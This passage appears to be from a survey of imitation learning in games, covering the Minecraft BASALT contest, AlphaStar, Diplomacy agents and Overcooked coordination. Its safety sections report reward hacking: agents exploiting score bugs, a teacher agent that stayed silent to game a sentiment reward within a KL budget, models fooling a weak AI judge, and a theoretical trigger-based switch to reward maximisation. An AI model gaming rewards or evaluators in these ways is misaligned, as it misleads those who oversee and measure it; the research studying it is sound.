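The number of teams rose from 37 to 63 in 2022. For comparison, judges also rated videos of two expert human players and an agent that pressed random keys. In the table below, zero is roughly the average competitor's rating on each task.

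| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' clone | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
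| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by combining cloning with scripts. A VPT model fine-tuned on the cave recordings moved the agent around, and networks trained on hand-labelled images detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts then ran fixed sequences of actions to build pillars, walls and doors. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the weaker human scores 100%, GoUp averaged about 59%, compared with 29% for the organisers' clone.

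UniTeam relied more directly on the recordings. Its agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to its own, copied the person's actions until the two situations diverged or 128 steps had passed, and then searched again. Voggite improved ordinary behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare actions such as pouring water. Voggite also wrote rules for what the agent should do after such an action, such as climbing down the mountain to take the picture.

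KAIROS returned with a different method, which learned a reward from both demonstrations and human preferences. KABasalt also tried to learn a reward from preferences. Both teams finished slightly below the plain behavioural clone. This is only weak evidence against preference learning, because the teams had to get reinforcement learning to work with a large pretrained network on a single older graphics processor.

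Both teams won research prizes for their ideas. Milani and colleagues write that KAIROS followed the contest's intent more closely than its rank suggests, and that in most such competitions a team can place high without following it. The ranking was therefore an imperfect measure of the research the organisers wanted, which is a version of the problem they were studying.

Shah's prediction about hand-written rules was only partly right. Teams that relied on them won in both years, but the rules took considerable work to write, and the teams' agents were still rated far below human players.

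### The recordings and judgements in BEDD

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the data from the 2022 contest as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD). It holds 13,928 videos of human play, about 361 hours, with the matching key presses and mouse movements. Twenty contractors recorded most of them for $20 an hour. Cave recordings average one minute and house recordings six and a half.

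In the dataset, 92% to 98% of the attempts count as successful, depending on the task. Success means only that the player ended the game on purpose instead of dying or running out of time. One "successful" cave search lasted less than two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 other searches, the player found a cave but kept exploring, so those attempts do not count as successes.

The second part of the dataset contains 3,049 comparisons by 65 online workers who had passed a short Minecraft quiz. The workers explained their overall choice for each pair in writing and answered further questions, such as which player had harmed the village or chosen a better place for a waterfall. The organisers removed 417 low-quality answers, partly by checking the written explanations for duplicates and irrelevant text.

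Milani and colleagues do not report how often two judges agreed on the same pair of videos. The share of draws, which shows only how often a judge saw no difference, was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses, compared with 80% overall in 2021. Better agents may explain part of the drop, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with online workers.

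Judges also chose which player seemed more human-like, and the human players beat the machine agents on this and every other question. Success at the task and human-likeness can go together, as they did for KAIROS, which had won both the main contest and a separate prize for human-like behaviour in 2021. But GoUp created waterfalls at a rate fairly close to that of the human players and did much worse on the other questions, including human-likeness, the choice of location and the quality of the picture, which a simple count of waterfalls would not have shown.

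### Do the recordings and judges convey the goal?

BASALT assumes that people can convey a goal through demonstrations and judgements even if they cannot write it down as a reward. Demonstrations alone leave much of the goal unclear, as with the Atari recordings. A player who passes two cliffs before pouring water over a third may have chosen it for its height or the view, or may have noticed it late.

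The organisers suggested combining demonstrations to get an agent started, comparisons to improve its play in general, and corrections to fix particular faults. For example, a person could point to a moment when the agent should have made a waterfall. The organisers considered the full combination too ambitious for the contest, so the results do not show how well it would work.

Human judges create a different problem. They see only a video, so an agent can gain rating points by looking competent. In one of the sample explanations in BEDD, a judge preferred a player who had not finished the waterfall task but "seemed to know how to navigate and move around". That was a reasonable choice, since both players had failed. Another judge complained that an agent "still behaved like a bot", although the question was about completing the task. We can't tell from a few examples how common such reasoning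 is.

In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues acknowledged that judges might overlook what matters or give too much weight to what does not. They did not consider this a major problem for the competition, since entrants should aim to satisfy the judges, but wrote that real applications would need judgements that reflect real value. Their approach makes the contest fair, but it also means that a high BASALT rating does not show whether an agent has learned the goal or what impresses judges.

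### New agents and fixed criteria in 2026

Recent Minecraft benchmarks tend not to use human judgement. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), for instance, has 80 tasks with exact conditions for success, such as holding at least one oak log. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps BASALT's tasks and human recordings but replaces the judges with fixed criteria.

The agent Mirror learns from videos of human play without the key presses. One network, trained on Minecraft videos and fine-tuned on human attempts at a task, predicts what the screen should show next. An inverse dynamics model then chooses the action that should produce that picture. This model learns the controls from scratch, using five hours of Mirror's own play. When an action fails, the first network plans again from wherever the agent has ended up.

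| Task | Mirror | Clone based on VPT | GoUp's scripts | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror came close to human players at finding caves and matched GoUp's scripts at making waterfalls. A version that also learned from recorded key presses did better on both, reaching 91% on caves and 45% on waterfalls. BASALT has eleven test worlds per task, and the agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so each gain is probably one extra success. None of the learned agents that Ryu and colleagues tested completed an animal pen or a house.

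Ryu and colleagues note that human play naturally contains mistakes and recoveries. They had to use DAgger to add examples of recovery for the paper's robotics and Atari tasks, where the demonstrators were trained agents.

The results under the fixed criteria and the 2022 judges' ratings differ most clearly for houses. GoUp's scripts succeed under the fixed criteria in 91% of games, almost as often as people, but the judges rated GoUp's houses at 1.11 and the human ones at about 2.3. Players have to build a house in the style of the village, and BEDD includes a sample explanation criticising a player for using the wrong type of block.

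## Keeping an agent close to human play in StarCraft II and Diplomacy

A policy cloned from human recordings can give an agent a starting point and then keep it close to human play during reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, VPT's reinforcement learning stalled without a KL penalty that kept the agent close to the cloned policy. DeepMind had already used such a penalty in 2019 for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Researchers at Meta later built agents around the same idea for the board game *Diplomacy*, where players need allies. AI safety researchers have also proposed keeping agents close to human behaviour to protect against faulty rewards.

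### AlphaStar and its 971,000 replays

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only part of the map. A game lasts about ten minutes, and at each step a player has roughly 10²⁶ options. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar by behavioural cloning on 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). They then continued the cloning on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, on a scale similar to chess ratings.

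On the official online server, the clones reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players. This is a strong result for cloning alone, but the rating is only 200 points above that of the weakest players in the replays and 2,500 below that of the weakest experts in the second stage.

AlphaStar then played against a league of its current and past versions and earned a reward for winning. Its network started as the clone of human play, and a KL penalty discouraged it from diverging from that clone. In some games, the agent earned extra reward for following the strategy of a randomly chosen human replay. A short summary of each strategy included the first 20 buildings and units.

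As in Minecraft, the human data led the agent to strategies that trial and error rarely finds. An agent that wins with ground troops will do worse when it first builds aircraft, so it tends to abandon them before it learns to use them well. The penalty and the extra reward keep the agent trying such options for longer.

After 44 days of league training, AlphaStar had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the game's three races, above 99.8% of ranked players. The penalty therefore did not limit it to the skill level of the people it had copied.

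Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of the human data in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and shorter training. The ratings in this table use a separate scale, on which a bot that never acts has 0 points.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
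| The same, with the penalty and the human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent ranked below the game's "very easy" bot, which had 418 points. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the clone's rating, and the KL penalty added another 380. Longer training might have narrowed these gaps, so the experiment does not prove that StarCraft is impossible to learn without replays.

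The human data may also have kept AlphaStar from exploiting its interface, which let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to use this advantage, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is a statement by Dario Wünsch, a professional player who was also on the team.

### Why self-play misses human conventions

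StarCraft has two players, and one wins what the other loses. In such games, an agent that learns by playing itself can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. This guarantee disappears when players need to cooperate, because cooperation depends on shared conventions. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same. An agent that trains only with copies of itself may settle on the left, and it will not learn from further training of this kind that people drive on the right.

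Diplomacy has seven players, who compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player needs 18 to win, and can hardly get them without help. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and an order can support another player's unit. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely from self-play and was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, DORA and agents trained on human data followed different conventions, and each did badly among the other kind. A single DORA playing with six of the human-trained agents did no better than average, and a single human-trained agent playing with six DORAs lost by a wide margin.

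Starting self-play from a policy cloned from human games helps, but the agent still drifts away from human play as training continues. The drift does not hurt its results against copies of itself, so the reward does not correct it.

### The piKL formula

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL that puts a price on this drift. For an action a, let τ(a) be the probability that the human clone gives it, Q(a) its expected value, and π(a) the probability that the agent will give it. The agent maximises

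Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)).

The second sum is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the clone's, written KL(π ‖ τ). It is zero if the two policies are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

The best policy follows in three steps:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the agent can only raise one by lowering another. At the maximum, no small shift of this kind improves the total.
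2. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a) / τ(a)) to equal the same constant, c, for every action with a positive probability under the clone.
3. Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) × exp((Q(a) − c) / λ). The factor exp(−c / λ) is the same for all actions, so

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

Dividing these numbers by their sum over all actions turns them into probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as evidence.

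Suppose a Diplomacy player can either support or attack an ally. People support the ally 90% of the time, but attacking has a slightly higher expected value.

| Action | Human probability | Value | Agent, λ = 0.5 | Agent, λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 90% | 0.50 | 88% | 6% |
| Attack | 10% | 0.60 | 12% | 94% |

With λ = 0.5, the advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of an attack by exp(0.1 / 0.5) = 1.22, which keeps the agent close to human play. With λ = 0.02, it multiplies them by exp(5) = 148. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.046. An action the clone never takes has zero probability at any positive λ.

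In a real game, the value of an order depends on what the other six players do in the same turn. The program therefore considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and applies the formula repeatedly, each time against the other players' latest policies. It then averages the results.

Jacob and colleagues compared piKL's choices with human moves in 226 games that the clone had not trained on. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted the moves about as well as the clone, and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than planning without a penalty, and predicted the moves about 6% better.

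Planning can make a clone more human-like. In chess, a clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 correctly predicted 53.2% of their moves, and adding a related form of search, with a penalty for departing from the clone's policy, raised this to 54.3%. In Go, the figure rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. A likely reason is that strong players look several moves ahead, and a clone that reacts only to the current position does this poorly.

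### Diplodocus against 62 people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used piKL inside self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. To predict the other players, Diplodocus draws λ at random from values between 0.0001 and 0.1, because some people follow habit more closely than others. After the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ set to 0.0001.

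That restraint is very weak. An action that the clone would choose once in a million times is penalised by only 0.0014 points, on a scale where a whole game is worth 1. Diplodocus therefore stays compatible with people mainly because it expects others to make human-like moves and learned the value of positions in games with such players.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Scores depend on the square of each player's number of supply centres, and seven equally good players would average 14.3%. BRBot, one of the comparison agents, had trained to play as well as possible against six behavioural clones of human players.

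| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The two versions of Diplodocus differ in the λ values used in training. The ranking covers players with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of opponents and the starting country. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

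*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the approach to the cooperative card game *Hanabi*. The human clone used as the reference again stays fixed throughout training, so the agent cannot gradually drift from human conventions.

### Cicero and negotiation in words

Full Diplomacy adds private conversations, in which players propose plans, make promises and sometimes lie. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, which combines a language model with piKL. They trained it on data from 125,261 online games. About a third of the games included messages, 12.9 million in all.

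Cicero's human clone predicts moves from the conversation as well as the board. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the clone predicts that it will, and piKL then checks whether England would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero also weighs its own interests. In one example, England offered to leave the English Channel if Cicero withdrew its armies from two areas. Cicero moved its fleet away as a peace gesture but kept the armies in place, because withdrawing them would have left it too vulnerable.

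Once it has a plan, Cicero passes the intended moves to the language model, which writes messages to match. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The players did not know they were facing an AI agent. Longer negotiations would be a harder test, because the limit of five minutes per turn may have helped hide Cicero's occasional contradictions.

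### Human behaviour as a safety limit

Staying close to human play could also make an agent safer. If people almost never circle for bonus points as the *CoastRunners* agent did, an agent kept close to their play will rarely do so either. It keeps to people's unwritten limits, but gives up some of the reward it could otherwise earn.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument precise in a 2016 workshop paper on *quantilizers*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions people take.

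If a player exploited a bug in just one of 1,000 recorded games of *Video Pinball* and got the highest score that way, an agent that maximises the score will always exploit the bug. An agent that copies a randomly chosen game will exploit it 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring games, so it exploits the bug 1% of the time.

In general, a quantilizer can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is among people. If D(a) is the human probability and h(a) is a harm that the reward leaves out, with h(a) never below zero, then

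expected harm ≤ Σ (D(a) / q) × h(a) = (expected human harm) / q.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the people it draws on. This limit holds even if nobody can say what the harm is, but it is of little use if ten times the average human harm would be a disaster.

Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten moves separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten moves can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is in human play. Treating a whole game as one action avoids this, but the agent then has to choose among complete policies.

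*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the stated reward can underestimate an action. If the reward may leave out unlimited benefits as well as harms, only pure imitation has a guaranteed minimum. A common human action may have a hidden benefit that offsets its harm, and a quantilizer that avoids the action loses that benefit.

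Carey also tested quantilizers on human recordings, including 380 *Video Pinball* games from the Atari Grand Challenge. The agents cloned only the highest-scoring games, much as Kurin and colleagues had done. The true objective was the game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which a Rainbow agent did to collect points indefinitely.

The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the reward-maximising agents in all three of Carey's tasks. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation in only one, a simulated hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in *Video Pinball*. That game is a poor test of the theory because clones of human players had scored below random play there in earlier experiments.

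### When the reference is only a prediction of people

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object that the reference policy in practice is a network that predicts what people do. An agent can stay close to those predictions and still do things that no person would do.

If people never press a certain button and a clone presses it 1% of the time, the clone still fits the recordings well, with an extra loss of only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per step. An agent that behaves exactly like the clone has a KL divergence of zero from it, but KL(agent ‖ people) is infinite because the agent sometimes presses the button. Cloning makes KL(people ‖ clone) small, which does not limit KL(agent ‖ people).

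Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus on about 630 unseen human games, and it still predicted human moves well. This shows that the agent assigns high probability to moves people make, but again does not show that it avoids every move people would never make.

The problem is worst in new situations, where a careful predictor has to keep many possibilities open. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator. It gives shorter programs more weight, and each extra bit of length halves the weight. Their argument runs as follows:

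1. Take any program that fits the recordings, and add an instruction such as "if a wall turns purple, maximise the reward from then on".
2. No wall has ever been purple, so the original and the altered program predicted the recordings equally well. The data cannot count against the alteration.
3. If the instruction took 14 bits, the altered program would keep 1/16,384 of the original's weight.
4. An agent that waits for a purple wall and then follows the altered program pays for this gap once. The cost is at most 14 bits, or about 9.7 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.
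5. After the switch, the predictor sees reward-maximising behaviour and expects more of it, so the agent can continue at almost no further cost.

The 14 bits are only an illustration. The actual number depends on how simply a program can describe the event and the goal, and "maximise the reward" is a short description. The number does not depend on how cautious the demonstrators were. More recordings leave fewer simple events unseen, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extremely slowly.

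Nobody can run the ideal predictor, and the theorem shows that such policies exist but not that an agent will find them. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in a language model.

### The teacher who stopped talking

In their experiment, an agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the language model Mixtral played the student. A smaller model rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received more reward for more positive replies. Mixtral also served as the reference policy, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

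With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. The agent used much of this budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent could produce this pattern only some of the time.

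A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour nearly certain even if its initial probability is only one in e¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly stay silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". This is a reasonable judgement, but they did not measure it in recorded conversations.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, although the average divergence per word was lower. A limit on average divergence per step can therefore look strict and still allow a complete change of behaviour. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple, inhuman behaviour with little total divergence. It does not confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, because silence is simple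 for reasons unrelated to this reward.

### A reference that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL penalty, because it rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability, but they propose a more pessimistic reference. It uses a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help.

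In the grid game, one model might give left a probability of 0.9 and up 0.1, while another gives left 0.7 and right 0.3. The pessimistic reference gives each move the lowest probability that any model gives it, so left gets 0.7 and up and right get 0. It asks for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the set of models includes the true demonstrator, no action is more likely under the reference than under the demonstrator, so an agent within 10 nats of the reference is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator.

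In theory, the agent asks for help less often over time, but a person must remain available, as in DAgger. Nobody knows how to compute a faithful version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several networks might approximate the set, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also accept that such an agent may give up some superhuman performance.

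### Other limits of the KL penalty

Recent work on generative models shows that a KL penalty can fail even when the reference is exactly the policy the designers intended. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, uses the same formula as piKL. If the reference gives two images equal probability, the reward alone determines which becomes more likely, so a faulty reward will favour the worse one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes more generally that the penalty limits the size of a change but not its direction.

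Increasing the penalty does not always help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to get high ratings from a weak AI judge. A stronger judge found similar exploitation of the weak judge's errors with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and with no penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly, on the theory that the reward is more accurate there. This lets the model move further from its starting point than a KL penalty would. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that the correction from an idealised version of this method can vanish while the model still gives some wrong answers.

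*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports an experiment in which a KL penalty made the results worse. Training without the penalty reduced reward hacking below the starting model's level, but a penalty weight of 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty helps only if the reference behaves better than the policy that training would produce without the penalty. Human play met that condition in no-press Diplomacy, where the conventions DORA taught itself left it in 32nd place.

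## Recorded players as stand-ins for human partners in Overcooked

Diplodocus needed a model of human Diplomacy players because it could not win without allies. Researchers study the same need in Overcooked, a simpler game in which two players cook together and share one score. They use recordings of human play to build a clone of a human player, so that an agent can train with the clone before it plays with a person.

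*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses an environment, now known as Overcooked-AI, based on the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At every step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

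### Clockwise or anticlockwise

In the Coordination Ring kitchen, the free squares form a single loop. The cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works equally well. If they choose different directions, they block each other.

An agent that trains with copies of itself settles on one direction for each part of the task and gets no practice with the other. Carroll and colleagues saw such agents keep colliding with people until the person gave way. Agents from separate training runs have the same trouble with each other. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten of them in this kitchen. They averaged 214 points (about eleven soups) when playing with themselves and 96 points (about five soups) when playing with one another.

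As in Diplomacy, self-play falls short in Overcooked because the players must cooperate. Carroll and colleagues use two tiny games to show how this differs from competition. When the person errs, the agent scores 7 points instead of the expected 3 in the competitive game, but only 1 instead of the expected 8 in the cooperative game.

### Seventy-six recorded games

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and recorded them playing in five kitchens. They discarded games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone, which removed the weakest players from the data. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long.

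For each kitchen, the researchers randomly split the games in half and trained a behavioural clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner. The other, called the human proxy, was used only in testing, where it represented a person the agent had never played with. Without this split, an agent could score well by learning the quirks of the clone it trained with.

They compared six kinds of agent:

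- a self-play agent
- an agent from a population of three that trained with one another, where a program regularly replaced the worst with a modified copy of the best
- a planner that computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks and revises it after every step
- a reinforcement learning agent that trained with the clone
- a planner that uses the clone to predict its partner
- the clone itself.

The reinforcement learning agent usually began training in self-play and gradually moved to training with the clone. When it started with a competent clone, it often learned to let the clone do all the cooking.

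### Scores with the proxy and with people

When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population agents scored far lower than when paired with themselves, and struggled to match the plain clone. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than all three, but lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself. This last gap measures how much score is lost when an agent's model of its partner is slightly wrong.

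The planners, which were practical in only two kitchens, were more sensitive to errors in their model of the partner. One planned moves for both cooks as if its partner would play optimally, and its score dropped sharply when it was paired with the slower proxy. A planner that used the exact proxy as its partner model did well, but one that used the other clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

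Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of learned agent. The table compares the clone-trained agent with the self-play and population agents.

| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Quality of the clone | Clone-trained agent with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions | Like an average person | Better than both, and than human pairs |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work by location | Like an average person | Better in one position; left the hard work to its partner in the other |
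| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction | Like an average person | Better than both, and than human pairs |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make soup alone | Much worse | About level with the better of the two |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter | Much worse | About level with the better of the two |

The clone-trained agent therefore did best where the clone was a good model. Over all kitchens together, its advantage with human partners was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, for example, those agents kept to one route to the serving area even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep clear.

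The evidence from people is also less solid than the evidence from simulation. One reviewer of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) for the AI conference NeurIPS noted that the error bars were separate in only two kitchens. Another asked whether the fixed order of the kitchens had let people improve along the way. Carroll and colleagues had also excluded 41 games, many because the person deliberately got in the agent's way to see how it would react, as some people would with an agent in public use. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

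### Fictitious Co-Play

Two years later, a team at DeepMind got better results without human training data. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random starting values. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half as good as the final version, and fully trained.
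2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them.

The different starting values lead to different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The three versions imitate different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent must adapt to them.

Agents did much better when they had also practised with less skilled partners. Paired with a clone of human players, an agent trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game, while one that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding more training partners also helped, up to about 32 self-play agents.

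In one-minute games with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play delivered significantly more soups than self-play, a jointly trained population of 32 agents, or an agent trained with a human clone. People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the clone-trained agent (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent beat self-play, as in the 2019 result.

The players' movements may explain why training with varied partners helped. People stood still much of the time. A self-play agent rarely sees its partner do this, but an agent that has practised with untrained partners has seen it often. In kitchens with two pots, people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both almost equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

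Strouse and colleagues' result shows that training with a varied set of artificial partners can work better than training with one mediocre imitation of a person. It does not show that recordings are worthless as training data, because they compared 96 varied partners with a single clone and had only five recorded games per kitchen, half of which they reserved for testing. Carroll and colleagues had already suggested adding several human clones to a population of training partners. They argued that each clone could be inaccurate as long as the clones together covered the range of human behaviour.

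Strouse and colleagues still needed recordings to evaluate their agents. They used a clone as a test partner to decide which agents to try with people, and they compared the agents' movements with those of human players.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions

A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so it leads its partner into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues considered whether this alone explained their result, and thought it unlikely. Gessler and colleagues later tested the idea by letting separately trained agents play together, saving every tenth situation, and starting later self-play games from these situations. No agent trained with a different partner, so the separately trained agents could not develop shared conventions with each other.

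| Kitchen | Self-play agent with itself | With separately trained agents | With separately trained agents, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

The agents recovered most of the lost score in the last three kitchens. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the agents had failed mainly because they met unfamiliar situations, much as a clone does after a copying error, and that the original game is a poor test of coordination. The conclusion is weakest for Coordination Ring, where the varied starts also raised the agents' score when paired with themselves, to 269, so a gap of 71 points remained.

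These tests involved no people, so they could miss problems caused by habits that agents share but people lack. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, separately trained agents performed no worse when paired with each other. Yet Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents used only the top pot in that kitchen, and waited beside it while the human partner filled the bottom one.

Gessler and colleagues also designed harder kitchens where, for example, only one cook can see the recipe. Self-play agents develop private signals, such as putting an ingredient on a particular counter. In one kitchen, these agents scored 145 when paired with themselves and −81 when paired with separately trained agents, because wrong dishes lose points. Varied starts raised the score with separately trained agents only to −55, and Fictitious Co-Play did not solve the task either.

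### What a clone of the average player leaves out

A clone learns little about situations that rarely appear in its few recordings. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, warn that an average score can hide such failures, because people often change their behaviour once an agent is in use, creating situations absent from training.

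Recordings of two people playing together can also misrepresent how a person plays with an AI partner. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that human pairs in Overcooked improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. With an AI partner, people tended to deliver the finished dishes and leave the onions to the agent, although this did not change the total score. A clone trained on human pairs would not reproduce this division of work. Carroll and colleagues suggest repeatedly recording people with the current agent and retraining the clone, a process similar to DAgger.

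Averaging across players can also make a clone inconsistent. If half the recorded players walk clockwise and half anticlockwise, a clone without memory may pick a new direction at every step, even though each player keeps to one direction. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses this by assuming that each person follows one policy from a range of plausible ones, and updating its estimate of that policy as the person moves. It predicted real Overcooked players better than the usual noisily rational model. The gain was largest for the most consistent players, whose habits are the easiest to learn.

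*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found in a user study that players followed several conventions. The convention that ordinary self-play produces worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered.

Other researchers build this variety into the training partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a network that learns to generate many kinds of partner from simulated play, then trains further on a small set of human recordings to make these partners behave more like people. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) links imitated behaviour to short verbal descriptions, such as grabbing onions quickly but less precisely, so that a researcher can request a particular style.

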